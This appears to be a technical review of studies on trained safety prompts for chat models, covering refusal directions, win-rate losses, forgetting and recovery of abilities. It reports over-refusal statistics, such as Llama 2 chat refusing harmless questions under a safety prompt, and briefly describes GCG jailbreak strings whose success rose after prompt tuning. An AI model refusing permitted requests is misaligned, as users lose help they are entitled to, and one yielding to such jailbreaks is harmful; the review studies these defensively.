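In another test, Zheng and colleagues replaced the 100 harmful questions with 100 AdvBench commands and kept the harmless questions. DRO then had to separate "Do something" commands from "How to do something" questions. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6 per cent, but the average win rate fell from 63.5 to 59.0.

The researchers suggest that features such as the textual format interfered with the method. If every harmful example is a command and every harmless one is a question, the direction that DRO labels as refusal may partly represent commands. Many everyday instructions are also commands ("Write a short email to my landlord"), so the trained prompt could push them toward refusal. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the paper doesn't show which AlpacaEval answers got worse. CodeLlama's win rate fell by 14 points, more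 than a third of the total drop across the eight models.

Collecting data for all three written prompts rather than one made less difference. When DRO used only the default prompt to find the refusal direction and then trained the short prompt, compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 4.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent using all three, and the win rate was 60.8 compared with 59.6.

The match between questions matters in practice because public safety datasets rarely have it. A developer who combines harmful commands from one source with ordinary questions from another creates the same mismatch, and probably several others. The damage in this test was moderate, but it occurred with the penalty in place.

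### Is overfitting the cause?

Zheng and colleagues say that ordinary prompt tuning lost general performance "probably" because it optimises only for specific tasks with task-specific data. They warn that it would need general data mixed in, and give this as a reason to prefer DRO, but they did not test it. The obvious check would have been to run ordinary prompt tuning with a few thousand everyday instructions added.

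Work on weight tuning partly supports the warning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on safety data alone can severely degrade a model's performance, and that mixing in general data weakens the safety gain. However, LoRA trained only on harmful requests with safe answers had little effect on general performance. The damage from safety data alone therefore appears to depend on the tuning method, and a tuned prompt might behave like either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

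Other differences in training may also explain some of the damage from ordinary prompt tuning. The paper describes the objective as the only difference between the two methods, but its appendix lists more. DRO ran for 160 training steps. Ordinary prompt tuning went through about 4,000 to 5,000 answers five times in batches of 50, which is roughly 400 to 500 steps if the good and bad answers shared batches. Both used the same learning rate, so ordinary prompt tuning had more steps in which to move away from the written prompt. Stopping it earlier might have prevented some of the damage.

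Most of the initial change to the prompt probably came from the unlikelihood loss rather than the target answers. The same model had generated those answers under the same written prompt, so the starting prompt already gave them about as much probability, on average, as any prompt could. The prompt could still learn something from them, because the researchers had removed the bad answers and their sampling method never chose the least probable tokens. Repeated passes also let the prompt fit quirks of particular answers.

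The part of the loss that penalizes bad answers adds −log(1 − p) for each token, which is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.99. The penalty is therefore largest for the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and in a fluent answer many of these are function words or the second halves of common phrases. The loss also averages target answers and bad answers separately, which adds to the effect. Under the default prompt, Llama 2 chat had 3,888 target answers and only 166 bad ones, so each bad answer had about 23 times the weight of a target answer. Training a prompt this way could plausibly make the model write worse text in general, and overfitting to the topic of safety would be only part of the reason.

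Zheng and colleagues give no win rates for training without the unlikelihood loss, so it is unclear how much of the damage that loss caused. The result is good evidence that a realistic attempt at prompt tuning on safety data can harm everyday answers, but weaker evidence that the standard likelihood loss would harm them on its own.

### How far to trust a six-point drop

The standard error for a single model is about 5 points, so most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The average over eight models is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.7 points if the 800 comparisons were independent. The difference between two such averages would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the drop from 62.5 to 56.3 is more than twice that. The one-point difference between DRO and the written prompt is well within the noise, so the data don't show that DRO improves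 everyday answers.

The comparisons aren't really independent, because all the models presumably answered the same instructions and they belong to only two families. But using the same instructions before and after tuning removes some of the noise from the difference, and the consistency of the result is reassuring. With the default prompt, ordinary prompt tuning lowered every model's win rate by 3 to 11 points. Across all three starting prompts, it lowered 22 of 24 win rates, left one unchanged and raised the other by one point.

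The judge is a bigger worry. *AlpacaEval*, the documentation of the test, compares automatic judges with human raters. A ChatGPT judge agreed with the majority of humans in 57.3 per cent of cases, against 65.7 per cent for a single human and 69.2 per cent for the recommended GPT-4 judge. Always choosing the longer answer would have done better than ChatGPT, at 62.2 per cent. The ChatGPT judge was also inconsistent. Its verdict on a pair of answers differed from the majority of its other verdicts on that pair about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the GPT-4 judge.

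Random errors of this sort are unlikely to have produced the drop, because they pull every win rate towards 50% and so tend to shrink differences. If a judge reversed one verdict in five at random, for example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. The true drop may therefore be larger than the measured one.

The ChatGPT judge's systematic preference for longer answers is harder to dismiss. When one answer was clearly longer, the judge chose it 59 per cent of the time. If the trained prompts made the models' answers shorter, the win rate could have fallen without any loss of accuracy or usefulness. Zheng and colleagues do not report the lengths of the answers.

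*Prompt-Driven LLM Safeguarding via Directed Representation Optimization* (2024) did not test knowledge, mathematics or programming. Its first version described ordinary prompt tuning as deficient in maintaining "the general model capability". The final version replaced this phrase with "general performance", which is closer to what a test of preferences can measure.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Google that trained safety prompts for the 1- and 4-billion-weight versions of the company's Gemma 3 model. It expanded an existing set of matched harmful and harmless requests to 300 pairs, split equally between training, selection and final testing.

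Their method also treats the two kinds of request differently. At the last token of the request, they compare the vector c that enters a layer's feed-forward block without the safety prompt with the vector s that enters it with the prompt:

λ = (s·c)/(c·c)

When the prompt has no effect, λ is 1. The loss is

L = − (average of λ² over harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless requests)

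and a larger ρ puts more weight on leaving harmless requests alone. The second term has a natural stopping point, because it is smallest when λ is 1. DRO's loss for harmless requests has none and keeps rewarding movement away from refusal. But λ measures only the part of s that lies along c, so the prompt could change the vector in other directions without changing λ. Dherin and colleagues report that the two vectors stayed closely aligned in practice, without an extra term to enforce it.

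On the smaller Gemma model, Dherin and colleagues' written safety instruction cut the success rate of harmful requests from 26.5 to 13.8 per cent but raised over-refusal from 11.6 to 19.6 per cent, much the same side effect as the written prompts had on the 2023 models. With suitable values of ρ, training made both rates lower than they were with the written instruction. Dherin and colleagues judge their prompts by these two rates, but a prompt can do well on both while making answers worse, as DRO did without its penalty.

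## Do strongly aligned models lose more?

The six-point drop under ordinary prompt tuning is an average over models that behaved very differently. Llama 2 chat and CodeLlama Instruct, the two with extensive safety training, lost about as much as the rest when training started from the default prompt, but far more when it started from the other two prompts. It is harder to show that strong alignment caused the larger losses, partly because researchers disagree about which models are strongly aligned.

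### Labels and a common yardstick

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, call Mistral-7B-Instruct strongly aligned. Zheng and colleagues, who also used v0.1, don't count it among the models with extensive safety training. In their tests, it complied with 86 per cent of AdvBench requests without a safety prompt, more than any of the other seven models, and still complied with 62 per cent with the default prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave it the first paragraph of that prompt and found only 17 per cent of its responses to AdvBench requests harmful.

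Much of the gap between 62 and 17 per cent probably comes from differences in how the researchers counted compliance. Zheng and colleagues apparently counted a model as complying with a request if any of 20 responses did. Zhao and colleagues generated one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token, and asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful. A model that complied in 5 per cent of independent responses to every request would have a compliance rate of 64 per cent under the any-of-20 rule.

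A model's refusal rate for harmful requests, measured before the tuning and without a safety prompt, is a better measure of alignment than either label. These rates are comparable between models only if the requests, the number of responses and the judge are the same. They should also be read alongside refusal rates for harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly aligned. Zheng and colleagues report enough to rank their eight models this way. Zhao and colleagues report safety without any prompt for only two of their seven models, and they judged a single response per request, so their models can't be ranked on the same scale.

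### Win rates model by model

The table ranks the models by the share of the 100 harmful training questions they complied with before tuning. The next three columns show by how many points ordinary prompt tuning changed the AlpacaEval win rate under each written prompt. The last column shows the same change for DRO without its penalty, averaged over the three starting prompts. The OpenChat row averages two versions of the model.

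| Model | Base model | Compliance before tuning (%) | Default prompt | Mistral prompt | Short prompt | DRO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 | 0 | −10 | −15 | −35 | +2.3 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | Llama 2 | 4 | −5 | −13 | −26 | −5.3 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2 | 21 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −6.7 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Mistral | 27 | −5 | −2 | −1 | −4.7 |
| Orca 2 | Llama 2 | 54 | −11 | 0 | −1 | −1.3 |
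| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | Mistral | 65 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −23.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5, two versions | Mistral | 67 and 58 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −1 | −16.5 |

With the default prompt, the two safety-trained models lost 7.5 points on average and the other six lost 5.8. If all the comparisons were independent, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the 1.7-point gap is little evidence that safety-trained models lose more. Orca 2, which has little safety training, had the largest drop, from 56 to 45 per cent.

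With the other starting prompts, however, the two safety-trained models lost more than the other six. With the Mistral prompt they lost 14 points on average, and the others lost 2.3. With the short prompt the averages were 30.5 and 2.2, and the share of comparisons that Llama 2 chat won fell from 53 per cent to 18. The first gap is about twice the standard error and the second nearly five times, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Orca 2 lost nothing with the Mistral prompt and one point with the short one, which suggests that its 11-point drop with the default prompt was partly noise or specific to that prompt.

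The base model doesn't explain the difference either. Vicuna and Orca 2 are also based on Llama 2, but they lost about 3 points on average across the three starting prompts, compared with 17 for Llama 2 chat and CodeLlama.

Still, the results don't show that the damage grows steadily with alignment. Among the other six models, Vicuna refused most often before tuning and OpenChat 3.5 least often, yet both lost little. The two safety-trained models lost more than the other six, but both come from Meta. They may share other features of their training that matter more than how often they refuse, and two models are too few to tell.

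The starting prompt matters a great deal for these two models. Their losses grew as the written prompt got shorter, unlike those of the other six, and it isn't clear why. Tuning may have to change each vector of a shorter prompt more to get the same effect. Under DRO, the short prompt's vectors did move further from their starting values than the default prompt's in all eight models, and they moved furthest in CodeLlama. But Zheng and colleagues don't report these distances for ordinary prompt tuning. The three prompts also differ in wording, so length may not be the cause.

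DRO without its penalty produced a different pattern. Llama 2 chat did slightly better than under the written prompts, while Mistral Instruct v0.1 lost more than 20 points on average. This gap may reflect the base models rather than how strongly each model was aligned, since the four models built on Mistral lost about 15 points on average and the four built on Llama 2 lost about 3. Within the Llama 2 group, the two safety-trained models lost about 1.5 points and the other two about 4, which is too small a difference to interpret. The objective and the base model evidently both affect how much a model loses, so "strongly aligned models lose more" is at best true of one kind of training.

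### The written prompt had already cost Llama 2 chat 19 points

All these changes are measured from the win rate under a written safety prompt, which was already low for Llama 2 chat. The model won 66 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons without a safety prompt, but 47 per cent with the default prompt, which Meta wrote for it. Ordinary prompt tuning then reduced the figure to 37 per cent, so the written prompt lowered the win rate about twice as much as the tuning that followed.

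No other model reacted like this. The default prompt lowered win rates by a total of 27 points across the eight models, and Llama 2 chat accounts for 19 of them. With the other two written prompts, its win rates were 48 and 53. The default prompt did little harm to the other seven models, so an average across all eight hides the large loss in Llama 2 chat.

Zheng and colleagues observe that models with a lot of safety training may become over-sensitive when they also get a safety prompt. The refusal rates support this: with the default prompt, Llama 2 chat refused 19 per cent of the held-out harmless questions and CodeLlama 22 per cent, up from 1 and 3 per cent. None of the four other models with individual results refused more than 5 per cent. Yet CodeLlama's win rate fell by only 2 points under the same prompt, so frequent refusals of "How to" questions don't necessarily go with worse answers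 to general instructions. Llama 2 chat's answers may also have become more cautious or less direct without turning into refusals, which a judge would mark down too.

### Safety fell where there was little left to gain

An operator would accept some loss of quality for a large gain in safety. Ordinary prompt tuning achieved roughly this for Mistral Instruct v0.1 with the default prompt, cutting its compliance on AdvBench from 62 to 26 per cent and lowering its win rate by 3 points.

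Llama 2 chat had less to gain from tuning because, under the written prompt, it already complied with no AdvBench requests and only 1 per cent of MaliciousInstruct requests. After tuning, it complied with 3 per cent and 1 per cent. CodeLlama's compliance rose from 0 to 2 per cent on AdvBench and from 2 to 7 per cent on MaliciousInstruct. These increases are small, but tuning was meant to reduce compliance.

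The jailbreak test makes the harm much clearer. The attack, known as GCG, adds a computer-generated string to each harmful request. Zheng and colleagues used strings that had been optimised on Llama 2 chat and applied them to all eight models. With the default prompt in place, the results in per cent were:

| Model | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
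| Llama 2 chat | 2 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 7 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Average of the other six | 70.7 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Ordinary prompt tuning left both safety-trained models easier to attack than they were with no safety prompt. None of the other six models became easier to attack than with the written prompt, and the attack success rate for Mistral Instruct v0.1 fell from 66 to 16 per cent. The average rate across all eight models also fell, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that tuning helped.

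The jailbreak strings were made for Llama 2 chat and only transferred to the other models. That could explain why Llama 2 chat's figure after tuning is higher than CodeLlama's, but not why the same strings had almost no effect on Llama 2 chat before tuning and worked once the trained prompt was added. Zheng and colleagues report jailbreak results only for the default starting prompt, so the effect on jailbreaks of the short starting prompt, which did the most damage to everyday answers, is unknown.

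### Two opposed prompts

Zhao and colleagues compared a wider range of models, but their method uses two trained prompts instead of one. They train a safeguarding prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests and an adversarial prompt to make it comply. Whenever the model writes an answer, the method uses both prompts and steers the answer away from what the adversarial prompt encourages.

The training data start from 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions written by ChatGPT. A model answers each one three times, under a safe written prompt, an opposite prompt that tells it to follow any instruction, and no prompt. This gives 600 pairs of request and answer. ChatGPT then labels each answer as a refusal or an acceptance. For the safeguarding prompt, the loss is

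L = Lₚ + Lₙ + Lᵣ

Lₚ is the negative log-likelihood of refusals of harmful requests. Lₙ is the unlikelihood loss for answers that comply with harmful requests. Lᵣ is the negative log-likelihood of answers to the safe instructions, and is meant to keep the prompt from making the model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues weight each term according to the number of examples it covers. The adversarial prompt uses the same loss with the roles of refusal and compliance swapped.

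Lᵣ partly protects ordinary answers, but like DRO's penalty, it covers only the training data, which here is 100 instructions and the replies sampled from the model.

When the model writes an answer, it processes the text so far twice, once after each trained prompt. Each pass gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which would normally be converted into a probability. The method combines the two:

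score = (score with safeguarding prompt) − α × (score with adversarial prompt)

Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.5 and always choose the token with the highest combined score. Suppose that, for a harmful request, "Sure" scores 5 with the safeguarding prompt and 8 with the adversarial one, while "Sorry" scores 4 and 2. With the safeguarding prompt alone, the answer would begin with "Sure". The combined scores are 1 for "Sure" and 3 for "Sorry", so the answer begins with "Sorry".

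If both prompts gave identical scores on a harmless request, the subtraction would halve every score and leave the order unchanged, so the model would write what it writes with the safeguarding prompt alone. In practice the scores differ somewhat, so the subtraction can rule out good words along with bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that raising α improved safety only up to a point, and they attribute the later decline to the suppression of suitable tokens.

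Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless responses rose as follows:

| Model | Written prompt (%) | Two trained prompts (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored 7B | 50.4 | 92.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3-uncensored 8B | 72.0 | 98.6 | 26.6 |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6 | 75.6 | 34.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6 | 92.2 | 19.6 |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6 | 94.0 | 15.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 5.0 |
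| Mistral Instruct 7B | 92.4 | 97.2 | 4.8 |

The two "uncensored" models were instruction-tuned on data without safety examples. They gained far more points than Mistral, which could have gained at most 7.6. Mistral achieved 63 per cent of its possible gain, and Llama-2-uncensored achieved 84 per cent. The method therefore did reduce harmful responses from the strongly aligned models, which gave few to begin with.

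Training the prompts added little for Vicuna and Mistral. A simpler method, null-prompt instructive decoding, also subtracts one set of scores from another, but it uses the model's scores under a written safety prompt and under no prompt, so it needs no trained vectors. It reached 97.6 per cent for Vicuna and 95.8 for Mistral, practically the same as with two trained prompts. For Llama-2-uncensored it reached 86.2, and training added 6 points.

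### The missing test of general ability

Zhao and colleagues tested general ability on only three of their seven models, none of them strongly aligned. They used 100 instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Each cell gives the result with the written prompt, then with the two trained prompts, in per cent:

| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins against GPT-4 | Truthful answers |
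|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored 7B | 83 → 83 | 13 → 20 | 53 → 53 |
| Llama-3-uncensored 8B | 88 → 89 | 12 → 14 | 56 → 56 |
| Guanaco 7B | 92 → 85 | 29 → 26 | 47 → 45 |

Guanaco is the only model that got worse. Its 7-point drop is about one and a half times the standard error, so it could be due to chance. All three of its scores fell, but the two win rates were measured on the same model with the same kind of instructions, so they aren't independent evidence.

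If the drop is real, alignment strength doesn't explain it. Guanaco 7B and Llama-3-uncensored were almost equally safe before tuning, at 72.6 and 72.0 per cent, but Llama-3-uncensored lost nothing.

The conclusion that the method "does not significantly impact" performance on general tasks is fair for these three models. The study gives no reason to extend it to Vicuna or Mistral, which had the least to gain from the method and might have lost more general ability. The results also can't isolate the effect of a trained prompt, because every answer went through the subtraction as well.

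### What could make a strongly aligned model fragile?

One explanation is that a model that already refuses nearly everything harmful has nothing to gain, so any side effect of tuning is a net loss. This fits the safety results in both studies and is reason enough to hesitate before tuning such a model, but it doesn't explain why everyday answers should get worse. Llama 2 chat had just as little to gain from DRO trained on the same 200 questions, and its win rate changed by +7, +4 and −4 points from the three starting prompts. CodeLlama's win rate fell by 1, 6 and 1 points.

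The target answers are also an unlikely cause, because the models had written them themselves and had little to learn from them. The unlikelihood loss is a more likely cause, because the bad answers that Zheng and colleagues used for it differed sharply between models. These were supposed to include both compliance with harmful questions and refusals of harmless ones. Llama 2 chat never complied with a harmful training question, with or without a prompt, so all its bad answers were refusals of harmless questions. Refusals made up about 94 per cent of the bad answers for CodeLlama, but less than 1 per cent for Mistral Instruct v0.1 with the default prompt.

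For most of the models, the two parts of the loss reinforced each other, since one made refusals of harmful questions more likely and the other made compliance less likely. For Llama 2 chat they conflicted, because one part made refusal phrases more likely after harmful questions and the other made much the same phrases less likely after harmless ones. A prompt that shifts the model's output in nearly the same way for every request is poorly suited to doing both.

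The bad refusals also came from very few questions. With the short starting prompt, Llama 2 chat had 140 of them, apparently from at most 14 different questions. Together, the 140 refusals counted as much in the loss as the 3,914 target answers.

This account fits the jailbreak results well. Training against refusals should make a model refuse less, and Llama 2 chat and CodeLlama became easier to attack while their refusals of held-out harmless questions fell to 5 and 0 per cent. Vicuna was an intermediate case, with refusals making up 45 per cent of its bad answers under the default prompt, and its resistance to the attack improved slightly.

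The link to everyday answers is weaker. Conflicting demands might produce a prompt that distorts text in general, and the fall to an 18 per cent win rate suggests something worse than a lack of refusals. But this doesn't obviously explain why the short prompt did so much more harm than the default one, when the bad answers were of the same kind and similar in number. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the mixture of bad answers, so the explanation remains an inference from their training data.

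### Borrowed answers

Another possible explanation is that the target answers are worse than what the model would write itself. Training a prompt to imitate them then makes the model's answers worse too, and the drop can be larger for a more capable model. This cannot explain the results of Zheng and colleagues, because each of their models trained on its own answers.

This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' results better. They took the answers for almost all their models from Llama-2-uncensored, because it refused about as many unsafe instructions as it accepted, but Llama-3-uncensored used its own answers. Guanaco was therefore the only one of the three models in the ability test that learned from another model's answers, and it was also the only one that got worse.

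Llama-2-uncensored, which supplied the tuning answers, also scored lower than Guanaco on the study's own measure. With the written prompt, it won 83 per cent of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while Guanaco won 92 per cent. After tuning, Guanaco won only 85 per cent. This suggests that training on a weaker model's answers may have lowered Guanaco's score, but the evidence comes from a single model and the drop could be noise.

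Zhao and colleagues tried answers from different sources for the two uncensored models, and safety changed little. On AdvBench, for example, Llama-2-uncensored gave harmless responses 96 per cent of the time after training on its own answers, 90 per cent with answers from Llama-3-uncensored and 97 per cent with Guanaco's. They concluded that the prompts capture a general tendency to refuse or accept rather than particular wordings. They didn't repeat the ability test, so it is unclear whether the wording of the answers affects general ability.

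If the damage comes from training on another model's answers, strongly aligned models could suffer more, but only because developers who align a model carefully often improve its writing too. A strongly aligned model with mediocre prose would lose little. Vicuna and Mistral were the obvious models to test this on because they also learned from Llama-2-uncensored's answers, but they were not included in the ability test.

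### Longer training and fragile weights

More generally, extensive training may make a model easier to disturb. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this for pretraining. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and tuned each on the same datasets, including Anthropic-HH, which is meant to make assistants helpful and harmless.

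Before tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It fell to the level of the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion, even though the researchers chose the best learning rate for each version.

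To find the cause, they trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to the finished weights:

θ′ = θ + ε

Here θ is the original weights and ε is the noise. The researchers kept the noise's typical size the same for every model and measured how much worse each model became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The benefits of more pretraining outweigh this growing sensitivity at first, but beyond some point further pretraining makes the tuned model worse. Larger changes to the weights make that point come earlier.

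The evidence doesn't support extending this result to safety training and concluding that Llama 2 chat is fragile because Meta trained it so extensively. Springer and colleagues varied the length of pretraining, not the amount of alignment, and they changed the models' weights, which prompt tuning doesn't do. Vicuna and Orca 2 also start from Llama 2 and share its pretraining, but they lost far less than Llama 2 chat. The effect also didn't appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and every model that Zheng and colleagues tested is about that size.

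The finding is more relevant to developers who tune weights on a safety set than to those who train prompts, especially in small models with very long pretraining. Trained prompts could harm strongly aligned models more if safety training makes a model's answers more sensitive to changes in its input vectors. Llama 2 chat's strong reaction to written safety prompts hints that it might, but CodeLlama's win rate barely changed under the same prompts.

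The design of the OLMo experiment would suit this question well. A developer could save one model at several stages of its safety training and train the same kind of prompt on each version, using the same questions and the same mixture of good and bad answers. Because every version would share the same base model and pretraining, a loss of ability that grew steadily from stage to stage would suggest that the safety training was the cause.

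## Is the ability lost or only hidden?

A lower score after tuning can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it. Prompt tuning cannot remove an ability, since deleting the prompt restores the original model. Weight tuning could do either, and most experiments on this question tune weights. They suggest that much of the early damage hides abilities rather than removing them, because a model can start giving the wrong kind of answer within a few hundred training steps while it still has the knowledge.

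### A model that answers "True" to everything

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues tuned all 13 billion weights of mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model. They trained it on RTE, a set of 2,490 sentence pairs, to output "True" if the first sentence implies the second and "False" if it doesn't. During training, they also tested the model on other tasks through in-context learning, in which the prompt contains one or more worked examples and the model has to handle a new case in the same way.

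After 300 steps, 90 per cent of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt contained an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers more than 99 per cent of the time when asked to translate English into German. The tuned model also wrote "True" when asked for a one-sentence summary of a news story about a Formula 1 race.

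They call this format specialisation. The format is whatever the training answers have in common, such as their language, length, style or set of labels. Every example pushes the model towards the same format, but what the examples teach about meaning varies, so the first updates should mostly teach format.

To check the timing, the researchers made a copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels. Training on the copy still teaches the model to answer "True" or "False", but not when each answer is right. They then compared the gradient on the real data, g, with the gradient on the shuffled data, f:

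cos(g, f) = (g·f) / (‖g‖ ‖f‖)

A value of 1 means that both datasets would change the weights in the same direction. The value fell from close to 1 at the start of training to about 0.2 after 400 steps, by which time nearly all outputs were "True" or "False". The first updates therefore taught the model almost nothing except the format.

The next table shows the tuned model's scores on eight other tasks, with one worked example in the prompt. The last column is for ProMoT, the method Wang, Si and colleagues propose. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the measure varies by type of task.

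| Task | Before tuning | Standard tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (sentence pairs, like RTE) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (true or false, word meanings) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| English to Romanian | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

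The average over all eight tasks fell only from 17.5 to 15.4 under standard tuning, because the gain on CB offset most of the losses. Without CB and WiC, whose answers are formatted much like RTE's, the average fell from 7.3 to almost zero. Tuning on OpenBookQA, where every answer is a single letter, reduced scores on all eight tasks to zero or very near it.

### Training a prompt in order to remove it

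ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning) first trains a prompt of 100 vectors for up to 5,000 steps with the model's weights fixed. It then freezes the prompt and tunes the weights for up to 1,000 steps with the prompt in front of every input. Afterwards, the operator attaches the prompt only to requests in the trained format.

The order matters because, by the second stage, the prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False". The format then contributes little to the loss, so training is unlikely to build it into the weights.

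This protected the other abilities well. Accuracy on RTE was 92.8 per cent, compared with 92.1 for standard tuning and 91.3 for prompt tuning alone, and the average on the six unrelated tasks stayed at about 7.2. Wang, Si and colleagues also report better generalisation, because the average over all eight tasks rose from 17.5 to 20.1. Nearly all of the rise came from CB, where the model got 37 of 56 questions right instead of 26. For unrelated tasks, the result is better evidence that ProMoT preserves abilities than that it improves them.

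The protection disappeared when the researchers trained the prompt and the weights at the same time, and the TriviaQA score was 0.8. A fixed prompt of random vectors did no better, and putting a written example before each training input gave a score of 0.03. For the protection to work, the prompt therefore has to learn the format before the weights change.

ProMoT worked less well on PaLM 8B, a Google model that generates text the way current chat models do. Standard tuning on English-to-French translation lowered its average score on the eight tasks from 26.1 to 17.8. Tuning with ProMoT lowered it to 22.4, which prevented just over half of the loss.

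ProMoT uses a trained prompt to protect general ability. This is compatible with the finding that prompt tuning on safety data damages that ability, because Wang, Si and colleagues remove the prompt before testing unrelated tasks. They list ordinary prompt tuning as harmless to those tasks for the same reason, and they never tested the tasks with the prompt attached. A safety prompt, however, has to stay attached to work. A prompt that is good at learning a format may well impose it on every request, but this is an inference from their explanation, and they did not measure it.

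The closest direct evidence comes from *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022). Its models learned to write summaries in one language, typically English, and then had to write them in another. They often used the wrong language, both after weight tuning and with a trained prompt. A trained prompt can therefore make a model repeat a feature of the training answers, such as their language, when the request calls for something else. The study tested only summarisation, so it doesn't show how such a prompt would affect algebra or coding.

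### The same pattern in newer, instruction-tuned models

Wang, Si and colleagues used models that had no instruction tuning and were already poor at several of the test tasks. *InstructReplay* (2026) suggests that chat models are no harder to narrow in this way, even though they have learned to produce many formats on request. Three instruction-tuned models trained on 9,600 short question–answer pairs lost an average of 35 points on benchmarks that require written answers, while their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, stayed within three points in every setting.

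The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. After tuning, the median response to prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, shrank from 190 words to 20. Solutions to mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42, which leaves little room for working. On questions that the original model had answered correctly, a tuned model failed less than 20 per cent of the time when its answer stayed within 25 per cent of the original length, and far more often when its answer was much shorter or much longer. Some other change could have affected both length and accuracy, but format specialisation would produce this pattern.

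A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores, such as MMLU, would have seen almost no damage. Tests of safety prompts therefore need to include written answers, and preferably their lengths. The DRO study of eight chat models did not report lengths. It trained its prompts on the models' own answers, so the training data contained no outside style. But all the questions began with "How to", and training could still have favoured any features the answers shared.

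### Bringing abilities back after weight tuning

If tuning only hides an ability, the model should be able to recover it without being taught it again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with facts about invented people, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps.

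The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had really lost them would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100 per cent when they retrained it at the low point, and 96 per cent when they retrained it at the end of training on the new people. They also found that a chat model that had lost its refusals after brief tuning regained them from a handful of examples.

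One explanation is that tuning changes which task the model infers from a request. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. This explanation fits Genewein and colleagues' probabilistic account of prompting, in which a model's prediction averages over possible tasks. On this view, tuning on RTE makes the task "decide whether this is true" far too probable for every input, but leaves the model's ability to translate or summarise largely intact.

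Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this idea inside four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task within the network. To find one, the researchers first record each attention head's average output when the prompt contains correct worked examples. They then run the model on examples with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure the effect:

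effect of a head = p(correct answer, with the replacement) − p(correct answer, without it)

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects. Adding it to the hidden state in one layer pushes the model towards that task.

Jiang and colleagues tuned the models with LoRA on several tasks in a row and tested them on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. In one test, adding the original HellaSwag vector to the tuned model raised the score by 7.3 points on average. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is particularly good evidence of hidden ability because it adds no information about HellaSwag.

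The recovery was only partial, because 49.1 is below the lowest starting score of the four models, 57.9. In the experiment with the original vector, the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result, which makes the method look somewhat stronger than it would be in use. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones rather than overwrite them. The experiments support this for the part of the score that came back, but the ability behind the rest could be hidden or lost.

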